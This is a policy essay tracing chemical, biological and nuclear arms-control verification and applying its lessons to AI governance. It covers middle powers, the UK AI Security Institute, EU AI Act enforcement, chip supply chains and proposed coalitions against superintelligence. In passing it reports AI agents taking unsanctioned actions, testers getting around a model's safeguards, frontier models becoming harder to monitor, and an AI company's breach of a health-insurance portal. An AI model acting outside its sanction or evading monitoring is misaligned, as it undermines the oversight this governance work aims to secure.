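The United States risked losing such business. In *The Chemical Weapons Treaty*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Spring (1992) had called the convention an "illusory search for a panacea" before anyone signed it. Opponents in the Senate later argued that the most dangerous governments would stay out or cheat, while honest American companies put up with inspectors. In September 1996 the Clinton administration called off a vote it expected to lose.

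Ratifications by other countries then created a deadline. The convention was to enter into force 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it. Hungary became the 65th at the end of October 1996, so the treaty would start on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. If the Senate had not approved it by then, American officials would have had no say while the new organisation hired its inspectors and set its rules, and American exporters would eventually have faced the trade limits. The Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated the possible loss at up to $600 million a year. On 24 April the Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed.

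The trade limits probably helped, but the vote does not show how much. The association had worked with negotiators since the 1980s and supported the treaty well before the deadline. It predicted a loss of only about 1% of the industry's exports. Still, the estimate gave undecided senators a commercial reason to vote yes and made it harder for opponents to claim they were protecting American business. The limits had less effect on governments that wanted the weapons for their security. Egypt and North Korea never joined, Israel signed but did not ratify, and Syria stayed out until 2013.

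By July 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes, under international inspection. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both well after the final deadline of 2012. The landmine treaty had no comparable effect on the great powers, because they never joined it.

Governments have still used chemical weapons since the convention took effect. Syria joined in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that its air force had gone on using sarin and chlorine. In March 2018, less than six months after inspectors confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stock, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia,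 which denied it. Inspectors have much more trouble finding hidden weapons than counting declared ones.

### Biological weapons and Nixon's decision

Smaller states helped shape the rules on biological weapons from the beginning. The 1925 protocol covers "bacteriological methods of warfare" because Poland proposed adding them, before any army had used such weapons on a large scale. In the 1960s diplomats still discussed chemical and biological weapons together, and the talks made no progress.

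In 1968 Britain proposed negotiating a ban on biological weapons separately from one on chemical weapons. Armies had used gas and still kept it for retaliation, but hardly any relied on biological weapons, so a biological ban looked easier to get. Several governments objected, partly because they feared that a separate treaty would make chemical weapons seem more acceptable. The Biological Weapons Convention nevertheless opened for signature in 1972, less than three years after Britain presented a draft. The chemical treaty took another two decades.

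Britain's proposal might have failed if the United States had kept its biological weapons programme. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that his country would give up these weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did. He also promised not to use lethal chemical weapons first. Campaigners have sometimes treated the announcement as a victory for scientists and public protest.

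There had been plenty of protest. In 1967 about 5,000 American scientists signed a petition asking President Johnson to review the country's policy on chemical and biological weapons. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near the army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah after an aircraft sprayed nerve agent there in a test. The deaths made people think about the weapons for the first time, and members of Congress began asking what else the army was testing. But the agent was chemical, so the incident does not explain why Nixon gave up biological weapons and kept chemical ones.

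Meselson had a more direct route to the White House. He had studied the subject as a government consultant in 1963 and knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, from Harvard. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists a paper on the 1925 protocol that he circulated privately in September 1969, two months before the announcement. In January 1970 he circulated a second paper, on toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Nixon's first announcement had left it unclear whether the army could keep toxins, and in February Nixon gave them up too. Officials were already reviewing the question, so the timing suggests that Meselson's papers had some influence but doesn't prove it.

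Jonathan Tucker, a biological weapons specialist, reconstructed the administration's reasoning in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002). An earlier review, *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives more weight to self-interest. Secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale, and defence planners feared that poor, hostile countries would acquire them as a cheap answer to American nuclear weapons. On this account, Nixon's announcement was meant to mislead those countries into thinking the weapons had little military value. Tucker also thinks the Vietnam War played a part, because the United States was under heavy criticism for spraying herbicides there.

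Critics in 1969 were angriest about the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, but Nixon kept both. If outside pressure had decided the matter, he would probably have conceded where it was strongest. Instead he gave up a weapon that the United States, with the largest nuclear arsenal, could do without. Outsiders probably had more influence on when the government reviewed its policy and which options it considered. Without them, officials might well have left the programme alone, since few people outside the army knew much about it.

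The 1972 convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed and soon afterwards greatly expanded its programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's deputy head before he moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement. Neither country had a way to check the other's claims.

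Outside scientists did not reliably fill the gap. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and in the 1980s Meselson found this explanation plausible, relying on evidence the government chose to show him. He could not take a team to the city until after the Soviet collapse. The team found that the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

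### Listening for nuclear tests

Outsiders had a physical advantage in monitoring nuclear tests. An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, so an instrument in Sweden can record a blast in Nevada or Kazakhstan without anyone's permission. Telling a small explosion from an earthquake is harder. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, while an earthquake comes from rock slipping along a fault. The two therefore produce different mixtures of waves, but the smaller the blast, the harder the difference is to see. A country could also muffle a test by setting it off in a large cavity.

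Experts from East and West first met in Geneva in 1958 to work out whether they could police a test ban, but governments never built the network they designed. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), by an Italian seismologist who took part in the later work, describes how two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, restarted the effort. After a meeting in July 1973, they concluded that occasional gatherings of experts would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with instructions from governments. Sweden proposed one in March 1976, and the disarmament conference set it up that July.

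The Group of Scientific Experts worked for twenty years. Its first chairman, Ulf Ericsson, was Swedish, and when he died in 1982 the members unanimously chose Dahlman to replace him. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, supplied the scientific secretary throughout. American and Soviet seismologists both attended. Their task was only to design a system for recording and exchanging data, so they did not have to agree on whether a test ban was a good idea.

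At first, analysts read the time and strength of each wave off paper records and sent the figures by telex over a network that weather services used. The group held its first worldwide trial in 1984. In the second, in 1991, it also exchanged full recordings of the waves by satellite. Data centres in Stockholm, Canberra, Moscow and Arlington, Virginia, analysed them. The Swedish and Australian centres meant that neither superpower had to rely on the other's reading of the evidence. When governments began negotiating a comprehensive test ban in 1994, they already had a largely worked-out monitoring system to include. As with Australia's text, the outsiders could not make the great powers want a treaty, but this time they had started work nearly two decades before the great powers wanted one.

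An American environmental advocacy group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), got closer to the nuclear test sites than any government had. On 28 May 1986 it signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three monitoring stations around the main test site in each country. According to an NRDC status report (1986), the purpose was to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had stopped testing in 1985 and invited the United States to do the same.

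Cochran (1987), the NRDC physicist who negotiated the agreement with the Soviet Academy, recalls in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. The first American team reached Moscow on 4 July and had a station running in Kazakhstan five days later. By the end of August there were three stations, each about 200 kilometres from the test site.

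The stations could also help settle a dispute about cheating. An unratified 1974 treaty limited tests to 150 kilotons, and American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding that limit. They had estimated the size of Soviet tests from distant recordings, based on data from tests in Nevada. But the rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves than the rock under Kazakhstan, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger from far away than an American one of the same size. The scientists could measure and correct for this difference by recording Nevada tests in Kazakhstan. Cochran reported that their early data were consistent with Soviet compliance.

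The Soviet government had its own reasons for cooperating. One of the American seismologists told the Los Angeles Times, in *Seismology Experts*, that he strongly suspected motives beyond science. A Communist Party resolution, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), confirmed his suspicion. Passed on 9 July 1986, the day the first station opened, it approved the work, told the party's propaganda department to promote it, and ordered an interview in Pravda and a television report. When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, officials had the stations switched off around each test, and over the next weeks the stations were out of action about half the time. But the switch-offs also gave a private American group advance notice of Soviet nuclear tests for the first time.

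The American government was less welcoming. According to Cochran, it told visiting Soviet seismologists that they could not see the planned station sites unless they first watched a nuclear explosion in Nevada and a demonstration of President Reagan's preferred measuring method. The Soviet side refused, so the two teams chose the sites in California from slides, maps and rock samples.

Cochran writes that verification had been the main American objection to a test ban until Reagan, who opposed the ban itself. The project's better instruments could not persuade a president who wanted to go on testing, but they made it harder for him to cite inadequate instruments as the reason. A Los Angeles Times editorial, *It's Encouraging*, noted that Moscow approved the stations shortly before the two governments agreed in principle to discuss verification, though it did not say that one led to the other.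 In 1988 the governments measured explosions at each other's test sites, and in 1990 they ratified the 1974 limit with new rules for checking it. The comprehensive ban followed in 1996, after the Cold War had ended and both governments had stopped testing.

### Brokers between AI rivals

The United States and China are even less able to check each other's AI than the superpowers were to check each other's nuclear tests, partly because training a model sends out no signal that a distant country can record. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that this gives some middle powers an opportunity.

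Tran starts from the fact that nobody fully understands how a large model reaches its answers, including the company that built it. Companies also keep the details secret for commercial reasons, and governments for security reasons. Regulators who cannot look inside a model rely on procedures such as audits, certificates and incident reports, so authority moves towards whoever runs procedures that others trust. If the two great powers cannot verify each other's abilities or promises, she argues, a technically capable state with ties to both can mediate between them, certify systems and translate one side's rules into terms the other accepts. She calls such countries "technological swing states".

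She describes three countries with different strategies. South Korea delays committing itself. More than half its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, but it is an American ally, and it obtained exemptions that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their factories in China. Singapore works with the United States, China and the EU on separate subjects, and its voluntary framework for governing AI draws on international standards that companies elsewhere already use. India tries to change what is discussed. At the G20 summit it hosted in 2023, it promoted development and inclusion alongside security.

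None of these countries has checked one great power's AI on behalf of the other. South Korea bargained for its own companies, and Tran notes that by mid-2025 the American government was signalling that it might cancel the exemptions. Singapore's framework is guidance for companies on managing AI responsibly and gives Beijing no way to check whether an American developer has kept a promise. India influenced the wording of communiqués. Tran says that her three cases are selective and that she does not offer a full causal theory. Her evidence supports the claim that middle powers can keep some room for manoeuvre between the rivals, but the claim about certifying rivals' systems is still a prediction.

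Another weakness of the idea is that neither an auditor in Singapore nor a model's developer can see how the model thinks. A trusted procedure can show that someone ran the agreed tests honestly, but it cannot make the tests good enough. The seismologists had twenty years to learn what their instruments could detect, and they could calibrate them against explosions of known size. A country that wants to be a broker on AI would have to start the equivalent work long before either great power asked for it. The UN's new scientific panel on AI can help governments agree on what the evidence shows, but it does not inspect models.

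### What the British institute can test, and who lets it

The UK AI Security Institute comes closest to doing this work. The British government founded it as the AI Safety Institute around its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, building on a task force it had given £100 million. At the summit, leading companies agreed that governments should test their most capable models before release. The institute hired researchers who could have worked for AI developers. Britain has no frontier developer by the usual definition, so expertise was most of what it had to offer.

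Companies have reasons to give the institute access to their systems. Its staff can draw on what British intelligence and defence agencies know about weapons and computer attacks, expertise that a private company cannot easily hire. In November 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published the results of pre-release tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers could usually get around the model's safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both described giving the institute access to protective systems that ordinary users never see, so that it could look for weaknesses for them to fix. The institute's 2026 account of unsanctioned actions by AI agents also came from its own tests, and gave other governments evidence they could not have collected themselves.

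Britain has taken a first step towards sharing this expertise. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in November, the two governments say they will explore exchanging methods for testing models and knowledge of what advanced models can do. Norway would gain skills that take years to build. But the statement creates no legal rights or obligations, and the skills would not give Norway the power to make developers hand over their models.

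Sceptics make the same complaint about the institute. No British law requires a company to submit a model, give the testers enough time or turn off the model's safeguards so that they can test it without them. In April 2024, Politico reported that several leading developers had not let the institute test their models before release, despite what they had agreed at Bletchley. A company that dislikes the results can release the model anyway or be less helpful next time. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill may also hesitate to publish embarrassing findings, even if nobody asks it to stay quiet.

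The earlier work was useful even though it depended on consent. The seismologists in Kazakhstan could stay only as long as the Soviet government allowed, but they still collected data that weakened an American accusation. Gorbachev, however, wanted the world to see that his country could be checked. Developers have a similar motive when a test makes them look responsible, but a much weaker one when it might delay a profitable product. Outsiders can test some models without permission, because their developers, including several of the leading Chinese ones, publish the trained model for anyone to download. But any dangerous ability in such a model is already public by the time outsiders can test it.

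Britain also seems unlikely to work as a broker between the United States and China, because the countries that American companies trust with their secrets tend to be the ones China trusts least. Britain is one of the United States' closest intelligence partners, so the Chinese government would have little reason to accept a British certificate for an American model. It might more readily accept one from Singapore or Switzerland, but neither country has had the same access to unreleased frontier models.

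Britain could make testing compulsory by banning the sale of untested models. It would then rely on the size of its market rather than the skill of its testers.

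## The case for using markets and supply chains as leverage

A government that bans the sale of untested models no longer depends on a developer's goodwill. Supporters of economic leverage want many more governments to use this power, because they think persuasion fails when developers can refuse without consequences. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacked effective enforcement.

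A policy adviser made a similar point about Canada at a private meeting in Ottawa earlier that year. The adviser said that if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada had no coalition behind it. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes the remark without naming the speaker.

Governments can penalize refusal to cooperate by setting conditions on market access, restricting supplies that are hard to get elsewhere, or jointly restricting trade with a country that lets its companies continue the risky activity.

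### How European law reaches an American developer

The European Union has gone furthest in setting conditions for market access. Its AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, so that regulators have someone to send their demands to.

Every such developer must keep technical documents about its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the harms that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has in mind include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

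These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In extreme cases, it can have a model withdrawn or recalled.

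Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign still has the legal duties and must show compliance in another way.

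The EU has delayed the law's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027, and its rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products until August 2028. These delays mostly help companies that build or use AI for sensitive purposes. They do not postpone enforcement against the developers of general-purpose models.

### What the Commission has done so far

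The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of getting its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set went to companies including the developers of some of the most advanced models, and asked about safety, security, outside testing and how they monitor their models after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published proper summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. If the answers are inadequate, the office can then test a model itself.

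In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the year's incidents with AI agents. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission had apparently not yet fined a developer or removed a model under its new powers. An open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to support the full range of penalties.

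The letter also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend largely on what developers declare about themselves. To check those declarations, the Commission needs its own experts and equipment. It is building secure facilities for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, but only 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff.

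There is some evidence that European penalties can change what a large American company does. In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. In September Google changed its search results page to stop giving its other services preferential treatment. But that law is more established, and a search page is much easier to change than a frontier model.

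The law also has less power over an unreleased model, because the threat to keep a product off the market is weaker when there is no product yet. A company can train a dangerous model and use it for its own research before selling it in Europe. Several of the summer's incidents happened during tests rather than in products that customers had bought. The Commission can still ask about such incidents, and companies that sell other models in Europe have a reason to answer.

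### Whether one market can change a model everywhere

European data-protection law influenced companies around the world because they had to rebuild the systems that store and process personal data, and it then made little sense to run a weaker system elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether the AI Act will work in the same way. Christoph, whom they cite, thinks it mostly will not, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give its European customers more documents. Iradukunda, whom they also cite, argues that the safety measures in the Act's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that the European version should become the global one because a separate model for each market would be expensive.

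Which of them is right probably depends on what the EU requires. A developer can publish a training summary for Europeans without changing anything for Kenyans. If a European test shows that a model will help someone make a pathogen, the developer may retrain it, and would then have little reason to keep selling the flawed version in Kenya. But it could instead leave the model unchanged and add a filter for European users. So the EU will have the most influence abroad if it demands changes that are cheaper to make for everyone than for Europeans alone.

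A company can also avoid a costly rule by not offering its product where the rule applies. In 2024 Meta chose not to release a model that could process images in the EU market, citing the uncertain regulatory environment. Europeans then lose access to a product, but its development continues as before.

Few other governments have tried to bind developers. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions and found that sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing risks, testing models, prohibiting certain conduct or capabilities, and reporting incidents. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Most of the rest were in guidance, strategies or proposals that a developer can ignore. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Some had set up bodies to test models, but almost none of these bodies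 could act on what they found.

Prohibitions in the sample dealt with what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as with what the system can do. A government that restricts only use usually has to wait until someone causes harm. Australia used its jurisdiction in this way with its inquiry into OpenAI's breach of a portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A government does not need a special AI law to investigate a foreign company that has caused damage on its territory, and the prospect of an inquiry may make the company more careful next time. But an inquiry cannot undo a breach, and it would be no use against a harm that left no survivors to investigate it.

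### Pooling markets, and why a coalition might break

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers to make access to their combined markets conditional on safety. Their plan, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), includes mandatory tests before release and independent audits. They name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU countries as possible participants. These governments would share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system, and agree on limits for frontier development in time for the June 2027 AI summit in Geneva.

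Pooling would help because a company can abandon one country more easily than ten. Governments could also share experts, who are scarce, instead of each hiring its own team. And a developer would have only one set of tests to pass, which might make it more willing to cooperate.

If governments threaten to exclude a company from their markets, it will comply when the revenue at risk, multiplied by the probability that they will really exclude it, exceeds the cost of compliance.

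Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year in the coalition's countries, and meeting the safety rules would cost it $2 billion in tests, changes and delayed sales. These figures are invented.

| Invented case | Revenue at risk | Probability of exclusion | Expected loss | Decision if compliance costs $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coalition is united | $10 billion | 50% | $5 billion | Comply |
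| The United States threatens tariffs | $10 billion | 15% | $1.5 billion | Refuse |
| One large member leaves | $6 billion | 50% | $3 billion | Comply |
| One large member leaves and the others waver | $6 billion | 30% | $1.8 billion | Refuse |

In the second case the market is as valuable as before, but the developer no longer believes the threat. American tariffs would hurt European carmakers and Indian clothing factories that have nothing to do with AI. Their owners would press their governments to be lenient, and the developer would expect this. It can refuse once it thinks the chance of exclusion is below 20%, because $2 billion is 20% of $10 billion.

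If one member leaves, that figure rises to 33%, because the company now has only $6 billion to lose. In the third case, the coalition survives, but its threat has to be more credible. In the fourth, the remaining members start to wonder who will leave next, and even a fairly credible threat, with a 30% chance of exclusion, is no longer enough to make the company comply. It would have been enough before the departure, when a 30% chance meant an expected loss of $3 billion.

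Each member has a reason to leave first, because it can ask the United States for lower tariffs or better access to chips in return, while the remaining members continue to bear the burden of pressuring developers. In *Digital swing states*, published in Hindustan Times, the investor Anirudh Suri recommends pooled bargaining but warns that governments will be tempted to make individual deals, as they were over tariffs. His demands also show how hard it could be to agree on a purpose. He would ask companies for local data centres, training for engineers and shared model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A government that wants the weights may readily give up a safety test to get them.

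American retaliation is a realistic concern. After the Google fine, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". The Commission still sent its first requests to AI developers a month later. But asking questions is the mildest step it can take, and removing a popular American model from the market would provoke a much stronger reaction. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress that November, which may have made retaliation less likely. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, EU officials hoped that a weakened Trump would be easier to bring into a global agreement on AI.

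By the same arithmetic, fines seem a poor substitute for exclusion. If the hypothetical developer had worldwide revenue of $50 billion, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, less than the cost of compliance. It could pay the fine and still not comply, unless the Commission fined it again.

The cost of compliance is also hard for an outsider to estimate. A developer that can satisfy the coalition with a regional filter may estimate the cost at well below $2 billion and comply without making its model safer elsewhere. Another may believe that a six-month delay would let a rival take over the whole industry, in which case it would estimate a cost greater than the value of any market outside the United States.

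### Lithography, chips and memory

A company may be willing to lose its European customers, but it cannot train a model without chips. ASML has no rival for its most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC makes its AI chips in a couple of plants. MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence, points out that other stages of the supply chain are nearly as concentrated. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of AI chips, and three companies dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need.

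| Stage | Main suppliers | Reliance on the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | A subsidiary in San Diego makes key parts of the light source; the Netherlands belongs to NATO |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan) | American equipment and design software; Taiwan needs American weapons and perhaps American forces against China |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | American equipment; South Korea hosts American troops |

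The third column explains much of the suppliers' caution. The United States claims legal authority over many foreign products that contain American technology or are made with it. If the Dutch government stopped ASML from selling machines to TSMC to slow American AI, the United States could stop the supply of parts to ASML. Both sides would lose, but the Dutch economy is much smaller. If Taiwan used its own leverage, it would risk losing the support of the country that might have to defend it.

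Governments have used these chokepoints, but none is known to have threatened to withhold chips, memory or machines unless a developer made its models safer. Since 2019 the United States has pressed the Netherlands to limit ASML's sales to China, as the newsletter *The Long Peace That Isn’t* recounts. ASML's chief executive has complained that restrictions introduced for security increasingly serve economic aims. The Dutch chokepoint has real effects, but it has mostly served American policy. South Korea has bargained on behalf of its chip companies' factories in China.

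Other countries have traded their advantages for access to AI. According to Chatham House, the United Arab Emirates offered capital, energy and its geopolitical position, and got advanced American models and a place in the American data-centre network in return. Chatham House's paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends specialising in one part of the supply chain as one of four ways for middle powers to gain more control over AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Anton Leicht likewise described bottlenecks as a long-term asset that creates some mutual dependence.

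A more confrontational proposal, published by the research organisation Forethought, is for countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to insist on access to frontier models and be ready to sell their chips and equipment to China instead if the United States refuses. The proposal concedes that this is far outside what politicians now consider acceptable. It is also awkward for safety, because carrying out the threat would speed up AI development in China, while a successful threat would give the country making it more AI. The proposal says that stronger middle powers could press for a slowdown, but most of its argument is about access.

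The summary *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* suggests that the United States might impose tariffs, share less intelligence, block Nvidia's exports or cut off American coding agents to stop middle powers from building their own frontier model. Leicht thinks the countries could survive this only by threatening to restrict the supply of ASML's machines and Korean memory, and he doubts they will find the political will in time. Countries that tried to slow American development would probably face a similar reaction.

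Withholding equipment would also work slowly. TSMC already has the machines it needs to make today's chips, and American data centres already have those chips. MIRI notes that chips wear out and become obsolete, so a developer without new supplies would fall behind, but that could take years. Meanwhile, the threat would encourage the great powers to replace their foreign suppliers. TSMC has started making advanced chips in Arizona, and China is trying to reproduce every stage of the supply chain at home. The leverage is probably greatest now, but hardly any government is prepared to use it.

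### A coalition against superintelligence

Researchers from Conjecture, an AI company in London, and the campaign group ControlAI have proposed that middle powers combine markets, supply chains and sanctions in a single agreement. The agreement would aim to stop anyone from developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. A companion paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, explains why they think such drastic measures are necessary. It predicts that a race between the great powers would end in dominance by one country, loss of control over AI, or a major war. A middle power that allied itself with the winning side would still have no protection against its patron.

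The agreement would work as follows:

1. A first group of countries signs and accepts limits on dangerous AI research, with a verification system that could resemble the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.
2. The agreement takes effect once its members have at least 20% of the world's economic output and at least 20% of its population. Until then, no member has to confront a great power with only a few small allies.
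3. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and imports of AI services from them. The proposers cite the trade limits in the chemical weapons convention as a precedent.
4. Members agree in advance which kinds of research are unacceptable and what the penalty for each will be. Penalties start with tighter export controls and rise through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to full economic isolation.
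5. All members impose the same penalty at the same time, so that a great power cannot direct its retaliation at one of them.
6. If economic measures fail and members judge the danger extreme, they may claim a right to use force in self-defence.

The proposers hope the agreement will never reach its last steps. As more countries join, staying outside would become more expensive, and a great power might eventually join to use the coalition against its rival. The rival would then have to join too or face the rest of the world alone.

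The starting condition is easier to meet than it looks. The EU and India together might just meet both thresholds, since the EU produces roughly a sixth of the world's output and India has more than a sixth of its people. They would bring ASML into the coalition but not TSMC or the Korean memory makers, so the United States could go on buying chips made on machines TSMC already owned. A threshold based on output and population does not account for the fact that a coalition that wanted to slow frontier development would need Taiwan and South Korea, which are among the countries that depend most on American protection.

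The chemical weapons precedent is also weaker than it seems, because American industry already supported that convention. With AI, the countries outside the agreement would include the main suppliers. Members that restricted American and Chinese AI services would take useful tools away from their own hospitals, companies and ministries to prevent a danger that was still only predicted, and voters would notice the loss at once.

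Even severe sanctions might come too late. If American or Chinese leaders thought they were a few years from superintelligence, they might accept almost any economic loss for the chance to get there first. The proposers acknowledge this and say the agreement depends on early adoption. If economic pressure failed, the alternative would be to threaten force against states with nuclear weapons. The threat would itself risk war, and a great power might reasonably doubt that the members would carry it out.

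The United States could also approach members one at a time. In 2025 Malaysia withdrew from an AI project involving the Chinese company Huawei after American pressure during trade talks. One of the proposers acknowledges that the first version of the plan did not address this problem and has suggested heavy penalties for members that leave. These might hold a coalition together, but they would discourage cautious governments from joining. The same proposer thinks the plan ultimately requires leaders who believe that superintelligence could destroy their countries, because those with weaker motives would be easy to buy off.

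Quincy Institute's *Workarounding while the international order fractures* finds that technology agreements between middle powers are increasing rapidly. But the agreements are mainly meant to build the countries' own capacity, and Brookings advises middle powers to keep their joint efforts modest and avoid confronting either great power. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* argues that safety advocates should shift their focus from global governance to national interests.

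LaForge and Orr's plan requires much less of its members than the proposal from Conjecture and ControlAI. Governments could begin with shared tests and audits, for which the EU already has some legal powers, without threatening an embargo. The plan could not stop a determined great power from building superintelligence, but it could give developers a commercial reason to have their models tested before selling them.

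## The case that middle powers cannot steer frontier development

LaForge and Orr assume that a developer facing a foreign safety test would rather pass it than ask the American government for help. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, expects the developer to ask for help. He takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously, but his essay urges safety advocates to stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI and to help their own countries cope with it instead.

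He criticizes market-access conditions as well as treaties and sanctions, because he thinks a strict condition in a large market changes how a company develops the model it sells everywhere. He suspects that European lawmakers intended this effect.

### Why foreign rules worked while few people noticed them

Leicht accepts that foreign regulation has sometimes worked, citing the EU's data-protection law. He says such rules succeed when mid-level officials negotiate them while voters and heads of government take little notice. Companies then organise themselves around the rules, and by the time a hostile politician takes an interest, the rules are hard to undo.

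He thinks regulators cannot repeat this with AI. Governments now see AI as central to their economies and security, and they hesitate to leave it to technical officials. The American government also watches for foreign rules that bind its technology companies, and European governments fear its retaliation. As a result, each new law now meets opposition before companies have adapted to it. He does not expect a change of president to help much, because even a Democratic administration would not be keen for Europeans to regulate American AI companies.

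His main evidence is the EU's AI Act. He considers the safety chapter of its code of practice an effective tool, but expects that a developer who finds a requirement too burdensome will get the American government to intervene. He also doubts that the information the EU obtains is worth the effort, since California's SB 53 already requires some transparency from developers.

Leicht expects even less from the United Nations, which he thinks has no real power over an issue when a major power objects. Campaigners had used the UN to call for "red lines", international limits on the most dangerous kinds of AI. He suspects that most people with power over AI have never heard of these red lines. Supporters reply that the text will be useful once the public is alarmed and governments need something to adopt. Leicht answers that American politicians would still gain votes by refusing to let foreigners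 decide. He has also argued that an equal slowdown would hurt the United States more than China, because the United States has staked more on reaching very advanced AI first and China would use the time to catch up in chipmaking.

### Why he thinks the attempts do harm

If superintelligence could destroy whole countries, even a small chance of preventing it might justify a lot of effort. Leicht therefore argues that middle powers' attempts to steer frontier development are harmful as well as unlikely to succeed.

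He writes that advocates of safety rules in the United States have to defend themselves against the charge that they want to import European ideas of government. He thinks they partly brought this on themselves. A European law might have changed American models as a side effect, but campaigners openly said they wanted to constrain American companies from abroad, which gave American officials a reason to resist.

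Advocates risk losing influence in their own countries too. Leicht says safety groups have hesitated to support new European data centres and frontier models because these might add another competitor to the AI race. A minister who wants the investment will probably stop asking such groups for advice, even on subjects where they know more than anyone else in the country. The groups are also short of money and skilled staff, so devoting these to influencing Washington leaves less for work at home. A middle power's leverage over Washington is limited as well, and using it to seek frontier rules that benefit the whole world leaves less for the country's own needs.

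This is the hardest part of his argument to check, because it rests on his own reading of politics rather than on polls or lost votes. He concedes that the movement did not yet have a reputation for wanting to regulate American business behind voters' backs, but he fears that the Conjecture and ControlAI proposal would give it that damaging reputation if the proposal became prominent. He would also leave some organisations as they are, partly so that new ones can publicly disagree with them.

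### Preparing for AI at home

Leicht wants advocates to start with defences against misuse. Criminals will see the populations of rich middle powers as good targets, and those governments have paid less attention to AI than the American government has. He sees an opportunity in their lack of control over AI models. American officials who worry about misuse may try to regulate the models, but officials elsewhere cannot, so they have to pay for defences. Europe and parts of East Asia are already rearming, so advocates could seek funding from military budgets.

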